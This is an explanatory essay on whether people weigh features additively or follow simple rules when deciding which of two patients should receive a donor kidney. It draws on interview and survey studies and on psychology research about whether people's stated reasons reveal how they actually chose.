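# Whether people weigh features or follow rules in moral allocation choices

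## What it means to weigh features or to follow a rule

A moral allocation choice is a decision about who gets a scarce good. Donor kidneys are a common test case. On one account, people make these choices by weighing features. They give each relevant fact about a patient some importance, add everything up, and favour the patient with the larger total. On a rival account, they follow rules, which can be as short as "whoever gains more years of life gets it" and which leave much of the available information unused. The dispute matters for representing a person's moral judgment by a few numbers estimated from her answers, because the usual estimation methods assume that she weighs features.

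### Why kidneys, and why pairs of patients

A patient whose kidneys have failed can live on dialysis for some years, but only a transplant frees her from it, and there are too few donor kidneys. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Lentine, Smith and colleagues, reports that 49,249 adults joined the US waiting list in 2024, while there were 27,660 adult transplants. That year, 3,743 candidates died while on the list, and another 4,901 left it because they had become too sick for a transplant.

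Someone therefore has to set an order of priority, which is partly a moral decision. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors, and software looks for the best set of trades. Many exchanges attach numerical weights to the possible matches. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) observed that a committee often sets these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way, and they tried to derive weights from ordinary people's judgments. They showed 289 online participants all 28 pairs of eight fictional patients, who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). They used the answers to estimate a score for each patient. In their simulations, the scores only decided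 between solutions that gave the maximum number of transplants.

In a pairwise comparison, a respondent might see two patients and choose which one should get a kidney. Each fact about a patient that may bear on the choice is a feature. Hardly anyone can say offhand how many years on a waiting list are worth one dependent child, but most people can say which of two patients they would favour, and a statistician can estimate a set of weights from enough such answers. However, this kind of survey records only the choice, not how the respondent made it.

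### One pair of patients

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the US public about kidney allocation. The third comparison in each interview came from an earlier survey, which Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had run to find out whether people give the same answer to the same question on different days. It looks like this:

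| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Obesity level | underweight | obese |

The survey specified that the dependents were elderly, and the interviews added a line for past serious crimes. The choice is hard mainly because of the first three rows, since B would gain ten more years of life while A has someone to look after and has waited longer. In the survey, 52.9 per cent of responses favoured A and 47.1 per cent B. In the interviews, twelve of the twenty people chose A.

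### Weighing

The weighted model gives each patient a score:

score = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (wₙ × xₙ)

Each x is the patient's value on one feature, and each w is the weight that the chooser attaches to one unit of that feature. The patient with the higher score is the one she favours. Suppose she cares only about the first three rows of the table, with a weight of 0.1 per year of life gained, 0.8 per dependent and 0.15 per year of waiting. (These weights are an invention for the sake of the example.) Then

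score A = (0.1 × 10) + (0.8 × 1) + (0.15 × 5) = 2.55

score B = (0.1 × 20) + (0.8 × 0) + (0.15 × 3) = 2.45

and A wins, just. The weights work as exchange rates. For this chooser one dependent is worth eight years of life gained, and a year of waiting is worth a year and a half. A slightly different chooser, with 0.12 instead of 0.1 per year of life, would have B ahead by 2.85 to 2.75.

People do not always give the same answer to the same pair, so researchers usually add a rule that turns the two scores into a probability. The most common one is the logistic choice rule:

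P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

where P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A and exp is the exponential function. With scores of 2.55 and 2.45 the difference is 0.10 and P(A) is about 0.52. Equal scores give exactly one half, and as the gap widens the probability moves towards 0 or 1. The size of the weights therefore carries information that their ratios do not. If the chooser's weights were all ten times larger, the exchange rates would stay the same, but the gap would be 1.0 and she would pick A about 73 times in a hundred.

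In this literature, the rule is usually called the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published a method for paired comparisons in 1952. Researchers apply it at different levels. Freedman and colleagues scored each patient profile as a whole and, as *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes, pooled all respondents' answers to get one set of scores. Boerstler and colleagues estimated a weight for each feature, separately for each participant, and theirs is the version meant to describe one person's judgment. Their main equation uses only the differences between the patients. A feature on which the patients are equal has no effect, and a difference of one dependent has the same effect whether the patients have one and none or three and two.

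A way of deciding is compensatory if enough of one feature can make up for a lack of another. The weighted model is compensatory for every feature, as long as no weight is zero. If B's gain rises from 20 years to 21, the two scores are equal at 2.55. At 22 years B scores higher, because the extra years of life more than make up for having one fewer dependent and a shorter wait. A way of deciding is non-compensatory if, for at least some features, no amount can make up for a lack of another.

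### Following a rule

Under lexical priority, a chooser considers features in a strict order, much as a dictionary orders words alphabetically. A chooser who puts years of life first considers dependents only if both patients would gain the same number of years, and waiting time only if they also have the same number of dependents. She gives the kidney to B because 20 years is more than 10, without considering the other rows. She would do the same even if A had three dependents and had been waiting for seven years.

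Another chooser tallies, which means she counts how many features favour each patient and gives every feature equal weight. On the first three rows, A wins two to one. Tallying is hard to classify as compensatory or non-compensatory. A's advantages on dependents and waiting time outweigh her disadvantage on years of life, so features do compensate for one another. But the size of each advantage has no influence, so B could gain fifty years of life without earning another point. The result also depends on which features are counted. If work hours count as a point for B, the tally is two all, and the last row is of little help in breaking the tie because it is far from obvious whether being underweight or being obese should count more against a patient.

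A chooser who gets that far and sees a tie needs a tie-breaker, which is a feature or a random device, such as a coin flip, used only when everything else leaves the patients level. One person Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought that the positives and negatives of this pair cancelled out and gave the kidney to A, who had waited longer. Most surveys cannot record such a tie because they make respondents choose a patient. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), which studies ties and hesitation, describes the earlier work on kidney choices as work on strict preferences.

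On the original pair it is difficult to tell these people apart. A weigher with a probability of 0.52 and someone who flips a coin would produce nearly the same record over a hundred repetitions, although the weigher takes three features into account each time and the other has given up on them. Changing a single number in the profiles separates some of the processes:

| Way of deciding | Original pair | A has 3 dependents | B gains 25 years |
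|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted model with the invented weights | A more likely, P(A) = 0.52 | A more likely, P(A) = 0.85 | B more likely, P(A) = 0.40 |
| Priority order headed by years of life | B | B | B |
| Tally of the first three features | A, two to one | A, two to one | A, two to one |
| Coin flip when the patients seem level | A or B, even odds | A or B, if they still seem level | A or B, if they still seem level |

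The weigher responds to both changes, and the second one reverses her likely choice. The tallier and the chooser with a priority order respond to neither.

Actual procedures often combine weighing features with following rules. An older policy notice from UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, describes giving up to 2 points to candidates whose hospital was within 250 nautical miles of the donor's, with fewer points the farther away it was. The procedure added points to rank candidates within each priority class, but the classes themselves had a strict order, so no number of proximity points could move a candidate ahead of someone in a higher class.

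An individual may also combine the two. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, describe a choice between two patients as a two-stage process. The chooser first edits the features one at a time. She may ignore one feature, shrink the large values of another, or apply a cutoff, a value at which a feature's importance changes. With a cutoff, for example, she might consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. She then combines what is left, perhaps by a tally, by going with the most prominent feature on which the patients still differ, or by adding up scores under the Bradley-Terry rule. Someone who applies a cutoff to dependents and then adds weighted features is following a rule and weighing in the same decision. So it is often better to ask whether someone weighs or follows a rule for a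 particular feature or step than to ask it about the person as a whole.

### Three questions

Arguments about weighing and rules tend to treat three questions as one: which patient a person chooses, how she makes that choice, and how she thinks people ought to make such choices.

Someone who picks A in the running example may have weighed three features, counted them, broken a tie by waiting time or flipped a coin, and the choice alone does not show which. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that the model which best fits a participant's answers may not be the one she uses. Cousins and colleagues criticize standard models on related grounds, using the example of a chooser who considers only whether someone has any dependents, not how many. A linear model cannot represent her cutoff, and a neural network might learn to reproduce it, but nobody could read it from the network's many parameters.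 How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A wrong account of the process may do little harm if the aim is to forecast her answers to more pairs of the same kind. It does more harm when the new pairs are unlike the old ones, or when someone wants the model's output explained in terms that she would accept as her own reasons. One interviewee worried that a computer's ranking of priorities might not match her own.

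The process a person uses also doesn't settle which one she would endorse. Near the end of the interviews, Keswani and colleagues described five strategies, including going with one's gut, applying if-then rules with cutoffs, and adding up priority weights, and asked participants how well each matched the way they had decided. Many participants confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy, which the researchers count as a limitation of the exercise. The set-up encouraged this confusion by asking participants to imagine themselves on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. But some participants clearly distinguished what they did from what they approved of. They suspected that they were biased towards certain features, for instance because being a parent made them value dependents more, and they hoped that an AI could be more objective.

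The wording of a survey does not remove the problem. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney, not to whom the participant would give it, so the answer is a moral judgment and not a prediction of what she would do. (In their second study, participants then saw a message that they were about to "give the kidney" to the patient they had picked, and were asked to confirm.) But "should" here applies to the patient. A respondent can think that B should get this kidney because of the twenty years, and also that a hospital ought to go by waiting time or draw lots, because she would not trust anyone, including herself, to compare the worth of lives case by case.

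The formal models contain the same mixture of description and recommendation. Cousins and colleagues accept that their requirements partly describe how people choose and partly state how they ought to. Their first requirement is that the order in which the two patients appear should make no difference to the choice. The logistic rule meets it automatically, so swapping their order leaves the probability of choosing A at 0.52. This is hard to object to as a standard for allocating kidneys, but whether people meet it has to be tested by experiment.

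## What twenty people said when choosing between kidney patients

A recorded choice does not show how somebody made it. One way to learn more is to ask people to explain themselves while they choose, as Keswani and colleagues did in their twenty interviews. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people which features should count in kidney allocation, and learned little about what people do when the features favour different patients.

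### Earlier studies of what should count

Gibbons, Cinnirella and colleagues (2017), in *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, held telephone interviews with 36 UK patients who had received a transplant or were waiting for one. At the end of the interview, each patient rated the importance of thirteen factors from 0 to 10 while thinking out loud. Tissue matching had the highest mean rating, at 8.66. Waiting time (6.59), gain in life expectancy (6.48) and number of children (6.24) were close together. A weight is an amount per unit, so these ratings are not weights. A patient who rates the number of children at 6 has not said whether one child matters as much as one extra year of life or as much as ten. Patients also didn't have to trade one factor against another, since they could rate every factor at 10.

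Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, held group discussions with 37 Australian patients. The six groups produced 23 criteria, which each patient then ranked individually. The researchers gave 15 points to a patient's first choice, 14 to the second and so on, then averaged the points. Matching scored 13.97, waiting time 11.08, and dependents and family circumstances 5.75. Because the researchers chose the equal one-point steps, the averages don't measure how much more someone cared about waiting time than about dependents. Someone who follows a strict priority order and someone who adds up weights could produce the same ranking. The rankings also didn't record which way a criterion should count, so a patient who put age near the top might have wanted to favour the young or to protect the old.

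*Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation* (Sypek, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,082 members of the Australian public and 206 health professionals. Respondents saw short lists of principles, such as priority for whoever has waited longest, and picked the most and least important in each list. They had to trade off principles in the abstract, but never had to decide whether two more years of waiting outweigh five fewer years of life. The researchers scored the answers with a statistical model built on the assumption that each principle has a value, so the scores would have looked like weights however people had decided. In written comments, many members of the public said they felt poorly equipped for such decisions and would leave them to doctors.

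Keswani and colleagues mention an earlier study of nephrologists (kidney doctors), who seemed to put health factors first and preferred to leave societal factors to policymakers. This preference concerns who should consider which features and doesn't show how anyone combines them.

### How the interviews worked

Keswani and colleagues published their study in April 2025 in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They interviewed twenty people in the US online between January and July 2024, recruiting them through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Participants did not need any experience of kidney disease. Thirteen were women, and nobody reported an age above 53. They rated themselves 2.31 on average for social questions, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). A sample like this can show that a way of deciding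 exists, but not how common it is in the population.

Each interview began with a briefing on dialysis and transplants, which included the average life expectancy on dialysis (5 to 10 years). The interviewer then asked which features should and should not count, first as an open question and then by going through a list. Three comparisons followed. For the first, a computer script took two features the participant had just called relevant and set them against each other, keeping everything else equal. Someone who had named waiting time and dependents might see one patient with three dependents who had waited one year, and another with no dependents who had waited seven.

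The second and third comparisons were the same for everyone and used six features. The third was the running example, and the second looked like this:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Obesity level | normal weight | overweight |
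| Past serious crimes | 0 | 0 |

Fourteen people chose A in this pair and six chose B, compared with twelve and eight in the running example. Both pairs come from the larger survey by Boerstler and colleagues, in which 63.2 per cent of responses to this pair favoured A. Keswani and colleagues picked the two pairs because many people in that survey had given different answers to them on different days.

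The interviews therefore mostly show how people handle hard cases. This was partly deliberate, because easy cases reveal less. When everything a participant cared about favoured the same patient, she decided quickly, and her reasons did not show whether she was using a priority order, a tally or a weighted sum, since all three would have led to the same choice.

The interviewer asked participants to think out loud, but also asked how they would determine who should get the kidney, encouraged them to give reasons and put follow-up questions to them. In a strict think-aloud protocol, participants only voice whatever passes through their minds, and the experimenter does little more than remind them to keep talking. These participants had also already spent part of the interview explaining which features ought to matter. The transcripts therefore mix thoughts that occurred to people as they chose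 with justifications they may have produced because someone asked. The next section covers whether such reports can be believed.

Two authors coded the transcripts independently. Some codes described what a participant said, and others interpreted what it meant for whether a computer model could capture moral judgment. The two discussed their differences, and the whole team then grouped the codes into themes. This method is interpretive, and the researchers acknowledge that their interest in modelling moral judgment influenced the analysis.

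### What people did with a single feature

Participants disagreed about which features should count. Most dismissed work hours. Keswani and colleagues list twelve participants who thought dependents were relevant. Others saw no medical reason to consider dependents or worried that doing so would be unfair to people without children.

People who agreed that a feature mattered could still use it differently, depending on why they thought it mattered. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, others as time spent suffering on dialysis, and others as a place in a queue that deserved respect. Participants thinking of dialysis often paid attention to waiting time only when it reached five to ten years. The researchers name four people who applied this cutoff. All four took the numbers from the interviewers' briefing, and without it they might have counted every year alike or put the cutoff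 somewhere else. But a real committee would also know how long people survive on dialysis, so it could easily arrive at the same cutoff.

Three people treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter. One of them, participant P18, said, "I'm also not really factoring in one versus two dependents." P18 thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. In both shared pairs, patient A has one more dependent than patient B. If P18 sticks to the yes-or-no view, the extra dependent counts for nothing in the second comparison, where both patients have dependents, but counts in full in the third, where only A has one. A weighted model that uses only the differences between the patients can't produce both results, because it has to give A the same advantage for the extra dependent each time.

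P14 reasoned in a similar way about years of life. In the third comparison, P14 chose A, who had a dependent and would gain ten years, over B, who would gain twenty. P14 thought ten years were already enough to do a great deal of good, because they could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult.

Seven people dropped a feature that they considered relevant because the patients differed too little on it. They had a difference threshold, meaning a smallest gap that they would count. In the second comparison, P18 saw no difference between one dependent and two, and considered a gap of two years on the waiting list too small to matter. That left the five extra years of life, so P18 gave the kidney to A. The weigher from the running example would also choose A, so the choice alone would not distinguish her from P18, but she would count all three differences.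 With her invented weights, A scores 4.85 and B scores 3.85. The two extra years that B has waited take 0.30 off A's lead, and the extra dependent adds 0.80 to it.

Keswani and colleagues report that ten of the twenty used thresholds or treated a feature's value in some other non-linear way, but they do not list the ten. They name seven people in connection with cutoffs on the value of a feature (age, dependents, waiting time or years of life): P2, P3, P6, P7, P9, P14 and P18. This finding is good evidence that a fixed weight per unit misdescribes many people, but much weaker evidence that they don't add things up. In an additive model, each feature contributes its own amount to the score, not necessarily in proportion to its value. Someone who counts dependents as yes or no can therefore still give "yes" a certain number of points and add them to the points for other features. P3 counted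 dependents as yes or no and also assigned points to the patients.

Other remarks are harder to fit into a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. P2 and P11 thought child dependents should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which suggested that the children were too. This is a feature interaction, where the importance of one feature depends on the value of another.

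When the interviewer asked whether waiting time had counted for more in the third comparison than in the second, P17 agreed and explained that the patients were now closer in dependents and in years of life. In fact, the gap in dependents was one in both comparisons, and the gap in years of life had grown from five to ten. P17 may have misremembered the earlier pair, or may have relied more on waiting time for some other reason and come up with this explanation afterwards. Keswani and colleagues present the remark as a case in which a feature's importance depends on the context, which may be right, but not for the reason P17 gave.

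### How people reached a decision

Keswani and colleagues attach participant numbers to most of their themes, so it is possible to count how many people they associate with each way of deciding:

| What the person did or proposed | Number | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a relevant feature because the difference was small | 7 | P2, P5, P8, P10, P11, P14, P18 |
| Chose by one prominent feature in a difficult comparison | 8 | P2, P5, P8, P11, P13, P18, P19, P20 |
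| Went by the most important feature with a significant difference | 4 | P4, P11, P14, P16 |
| Assigned points or scores to the patients | 4 | P1, P3, P4, P15 |
| Gave possibly unfair features little or no weight, or kept them as tie-breakers | 3 | P1, P4, P5 |

Some participants appear in more than one row, and P4 and P11 each appear in three. Five of the seven people who dropped small differences also chose by one prominent feature, which makes sense, because someone who keeps ruling out features may end up with only one. The counts are best read as minimums, since not everyone got the same follow-up questions and a participant missing from a row may not have mentioned the point.

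P4 gave the clearest description of a priority order. Years of life came first and dependents second, "But that's only if the first factor is close." This is nearly lexical priority, except that the patients only had to be close on the first feature, not tied. P4 did not say how close, and the second comparison could not have shown this, because A wins on dependents if 25 and 20 years are close and on years of life if they are not. P4 also appears among the people who assigned points, so even P4 did not use a priority order alone.

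P15 worked with points. In the second comparison, patient A got three, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and patient B got two, for work hours and waiting time. P15 then went beyond a tally by adding, "I weigh dependents to be higher," and saying the same of years of life. Since A already had more points, it isn't clear whether the extra weight affected the choice. In the third comparison, P15 used only the most important feature, which the researchers describe as a way to decide when the points are tied.

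P3 had an order of importance that could be overruled. Waiting time mattered, but a newcomer to the list with one year to live "has to trump somebody who's been on the list for 10 years." Someone who weighs features might say this because enough urgency can make up for a shorter wait. Someone who follows a rule might also say it, if the rule ranks patients by waiting time but puts those who are about to die first. To tell the two apart, the interviewer would have had to ask about newcomers with two, three and four years to live, and see whether P3's answer also depended on how long the other patient had waited.

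Eleven people appear in at least one of the two rows about choosing by a single feature, and four appear in the row about points, with only P4 in both groups. These counts don't show that rule-followers outnumber weighers by eleven to four, because people in different rows sometimes chose in much the same way. P13, who saw a tie in the running example and chose A for the longer wait, is in the row for one prominent feature, and P15 is in the row for points. In that comparison, both considered several features, found no clear winner and let one feature decide. P5 was also stuck, but chose B for the extra years of life "in a spot of indecisiveness". For P5 and P13, the single feature was the last step of a longer process, and some of the earlier steps may have been a kind of weighing.

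The row about tie-breakers is ambiguous too. Some participants were uneasy about features that a patient cannot control, such as obesity with a genetic cause, and about non-medical features such as dependents. The researchers group together participants who would give these features a low weight, give them no weight, or use them only to break ties, so we cannot tell how many of the three wanted a tie-breaker in the strict sense. The difference between a low weight and a tie-breaker may be small in practice anyway. A low weight changes the result only when the other features leave the patients nearly level, and people may well describe such patients as tied.

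Six participants (P6, P7, P9, P10, P12 and P17) are in none of the three rows about single features and points. P12 tried to assign points but had trouble choosing when the two patients came out equal. P7 and P8 either never described a completely clear strategy or did not apply the same one throughout, though the researchers also count P8 among those who chose by one prominent feature.

Keswani and colleagues had only three choices from each person, so they could not check whether the rules people used to describe their own choices predicted their later ones. They acknowledge that testing a model of someone's judgment would require that person's answers to many more pairs. To test P4's rule, researchers could write down the order of features, define "close" and compare the rule's predictions with P4's answers to thirty new pairs.

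### What people called their own method

After the comparisons, participants used a scale from "not at all" to "perfectly" to rate the five descriptions of ways to decide. Three were informal: following one's gut, choosing whatever one would regret least, and choosing whatever gives the most satisfaction or pride. The fourth was a series of if-then statements with cutoffs. The fifth was to give each feature a priority weight and then try to add or compare the weights.

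Most participants picked the fifth description as the best match, and the if-then statements came second. Some said they had been trying to assign priority weights. Their reasons for individual choices had suggested otherwise, since many more people had described pruning the features or deciding by one of them than had described assigning points. If people know how they decide, their choice of description favours weighing.

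Participants who chose the fifth description may not have added up weights. Its wording is that a person who uses priority weights tries to "add and/or compare the weights for different features", which also covers someone who only compares the weights and then goes by the feature with the largest one. That person is following a priority order. P4 and P15 could both have chosen this description honestly. None of the five descriptions included deciding by the most important feature on which the patients differ, or simply counting the points in each patient's favour. The closest alternative was "a bunch of if-then statements", which sounds more like programming than like how a person thinks. Many participants tended to describe the policy they would recommend, which may also have favoured the fifth description, since giving every relevant feature its proper weight is an attractive policy. Keswani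 and colleagues conclude that the five descriptions were not very useful for finding out how people decided, and that the reasons people gave for particular choices were more informative.

When the interviewer asked how much weight they gave each factor, participants could only give relative weights. P7, for example, gave more weight to the transplant's chance of success than to other factors, and less to factors with little direct effect on it, such as dependents. Their failure to give numbers is compatible with both weighing features and following rules, because even people who weigh features can hardly ever say offhand how much of one would make up for another.

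Asking people which features they weigh more heavily is not always enough to predict which patient they would choose. In the running example, a slightly larger weight on years of life put B ahead of A, although the order of the weigher's three weights stayed the same.

### Changed opinions and missing facts

Four of the twenty (P8, P9, P11 and P13) changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. P8 and P11 reconsidered dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. P13 had said work hours should not matter, but while thinking about the second comparison began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. In a weighted model, P13's weight on work hours would have risen from zero within a few minutes, so there would have been no single set of weights to find.

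Keswani and colleagues see these changes as a learning process, in which people work out what they think. This is plausible for members of the public who had perhaps never thought about kidney allocation before. It also means the interviews may have changed the judgments they were supposed to record. Nobody asks a person clicking through sixty pairs in a survey why she ignores dependents, so she may keep ignoring them. The researchers think discussion could be desirable if it leads to a better representation of what people finally prefer. But then a model based on interviews could differ from one based on a survey without discussion, even for the same person.

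Six of the twenty expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. P12, P14, P16 and P17 wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. People may make assumptions when information is missing. In the running example, P14 chose A after imagining that A's dependent was a child. The profile gave only the number of dependents, and in the original survey the dependents were elderly. If P14 pictured an elderly parent on another day, the argument about leaving behind a young adult would no longer apply, and P14 might choose B without changing any weight or rule.

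## Whether stated reasons reveal how a choice was made

In the kidney interviews, participant P18 said that one dependent or two made no difference. It is tempting to conclude that P18 chose by a rule that treats dependents as a yes-or-no matter. Moving from what someone says to how she chose requires four premises:

1. The considerations that settled the choice passed through her mind while she was choosing.
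2. Her words report those considerations, and not an explanation she worked out afterwards.
3. Having to speak did not change how she chose.
4. Her words fit the way of deciding that researchers infer from them better than they fit its rivals.

Most of the debate in psychology concerns whether people are aware of how they choose, how they explain their choices later, and the effects of speaking. Whether people's words show which way they decided matters just as much here, because the same sentence can often describe either weighing features or following a rule.

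### The case for thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended verbal reports as evidence by proposing how people produce them. In their model, short-term memory holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person is attending to. When she thinks aloud, she puts some of those items into words. New items soon displace them, and only some reach long-term memory, where she may not be able to recall them later.

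Mental arithmetic illustrates the model's predictions. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 can report intermediate results such as 315 because she has to hold them in short-term memory, while someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly and has no intermediate step to report. Steps that a person has practiced often enough also stop passing through short-term memory, so someone's failure to mention a step doesn't prove that she skipped it. A person who glances at two patients and feels that one is more deserving may have nothing to report except that feeling.

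Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of speech. At Level 1, a person says what is already in her mind as words. At Level 2, she first puts a nonverbal thought, such as a mental picture of a patient on dialysis, into words. At Level 3, she has to select, infer or explain. They predicted that the first two levels might slow her down a little but would not change the course of her thinking. A request for reasons could change it, because she would have to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored.

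Reports given after a task are less reliable than those given during it. Immediately afterwards, some of what a participant attended to is still in short-term memory. Later she has to retrieve it, and memories of similar trials interfere with one another, which is a serious problem if she has just judged sixty kidney pairs built from the same features. Answers to general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" are less reliable still, because she may generalize from a few episodes she recalls or rely on her knowledge of how one ought to do such tasks. When participants in the kidney interviews rated descriptions of their strategy, many similarly began recommending a policy rather than describing what they had done.

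An unprompted remark is also better evidence than a yes-or-no answer. A person asked whether she used a tie-breaker could say "yes" without remembering anything. If she remarks unprompted that the patients seem equal and that she'll go by waiting time, it is more likely that she was actually thinking this.

Ericsson and Simon wanted researchers to treat speech as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like response times or eye movements, rather than as a direct view of the mind. By this standard, a good account of participant P4 would predict both which patient P4 chooses and what P4 says while choosing.

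### Influences that people do not notice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) doubted that people are aware of what influences them. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everybody denied its influence when asked about it.

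According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who seem to introspect are judging which causes would be plausible. For example, a stocking's knit is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. They also reported an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which participants read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the file described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then judged her and said how each fact had influenced them. The reported influences correlated with the actual ones at 0.94 for judgments of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much participants liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. People who never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would affect them did about as well on each judgment. Even an accurate report may therefore draw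 on common knowledge rather than awareness of one's own thinking.

These correlations compare group averages across only five facts, so they are weak evidence of whether any particular participant knew what had influenced her. Critics objected to the statistics, and one reanalysis concluded that participants did have some access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

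Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review by Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) of studies that compared how much experts said they relied on each piece of information with weights fitted to their judgments. Most of the studies involved clinical psychologists assessing patients or stockbrokers assessing stocks. Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies, but Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all the studies found some agreement, which they attributed to professional training. Fitted weights are a doubtful standard for judging the experts' reports, however. If a stockbroker considers a company's growth only when it passes a cutoff, no single weight describes what she does, so her own statement may disagree with the fitted weight and be more accurate.

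*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested people's awareness of moral principles by first establishing that their judgments followed a principle and then asking them about it. On a website, 332 people rated how permissible a harmful act or omission was in each of 32 scenarios. The scenarios formed 18 pairs, with the two scenarios in each pair differing in one respect: whether the harm came from an action or an omission, was a means or a side effect, or involved physical contact. In 17 of the 18 pairs, average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction.

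Participants then saw pairs of scenarios that they had rated differently and explained their ratings. Coders checked whether each of 526 explanations could account for the difference. For pairs contrasting actions with omissions, 81 per cent of explanations could, compared with 60 per cent for pairs that differed in contact and only 32 per cent for pairs contrasting means with side effects. In 17 per cent of explanations about means and side effects, people denied that there was any moral difference between the two scenarios.

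A moral judgment can thus depend on a distinction that the person making it can't state. The study shows less about what people were thinking as they judged, because they explained their judgments only after rating all the scenarios. Someone who could state a principle by then may not have used it in their ratings.

People choosing between kidney patients can probably say that they considered a feature such as dependents, because the profiles list the features by name and most are plausible reasons for a choice. They may still not mention reasons they disapprove of. Cushman and colleagues found that participants could often identify physical contact as the difference between cases but were reluctant to endorse it as morally valid, and a person whose choice depended on obesity might feel the same. People have more difficulty reporting how they combined the features, because the profiles don't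 state how much each one should count relative to the others.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

A person may also be aware of her reasons when she chooses and later give different ones. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to study such explanations. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email. A lightly glued slip of paper then came away from the first page, reversing the meaning of two statements. Participants turned back to that page, read aloud three of their answers, including those to the two reversed statements, and explained them. Someone who had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now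 appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and half of the reversed issues. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts and judged which side each explanation supported. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Many of these views had been more than mild. Undetected reversals moved the answer by 4.4 points on average, and even when the original answer was at the end of the scale, nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed.

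Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. In the first experiment on it, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected before they gave their explanation. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 per cent of the switches went undetected at the time. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

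People can therefore give a fluent, sensible reason for a choice even if that reason didn't lead to it. If an interviewer told a participant who had chosen A in the running example that she had chosen B, she might well defend B by citing the twenty years of life. But because the experimenters misled participants about what they had chosen, the experiment doesn't show how often people misreport their reasons for choices they really made. The participants were also explaining a choice after making it. People who speak before they choose have no finished choice to defend, although someone who leans towards A at first glance may spend the remaining time justifying it.

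More recent work is more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes and then reported how they had chosen. Using computational models that allowed for different strategies, they identified the process each person's choices revealed and compared it with that person's report. Accuracy varied substantially, but participants were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

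This evidence is closer to the kidney problem than the stocking experiment is, because it concerns how people combine features they know about. It is also a reason not to dismiss every report people give afterwards. However, the researchers had to infer the true process from people's choices. When two processes predict the same choices, as weighing and a priority order do for many kidney pairs, this method can't show whether the person described the right one.

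Having people speak while they choose still has an advantage over asking them afterwards. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) found substantial forgetting or fabrication in later reports on all four tasks it studied. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while deciding said more, and revealed more of the intermediate steps, than people who spoke afterwards.

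### Whether speaking changes the choice

Russo and colleagues also found that thinking aloud changed accuracy in two of their four tasks, simple addition and a choice between two gambles. The gamble result is worrying because choosing which of two patients gets a kidney also requires comparing two options on more than one feature. However, in a meta-analysis of 94 studies, Fox and colleagues (2011) found no evidence that prompting people to think aloud changes their behaviour.

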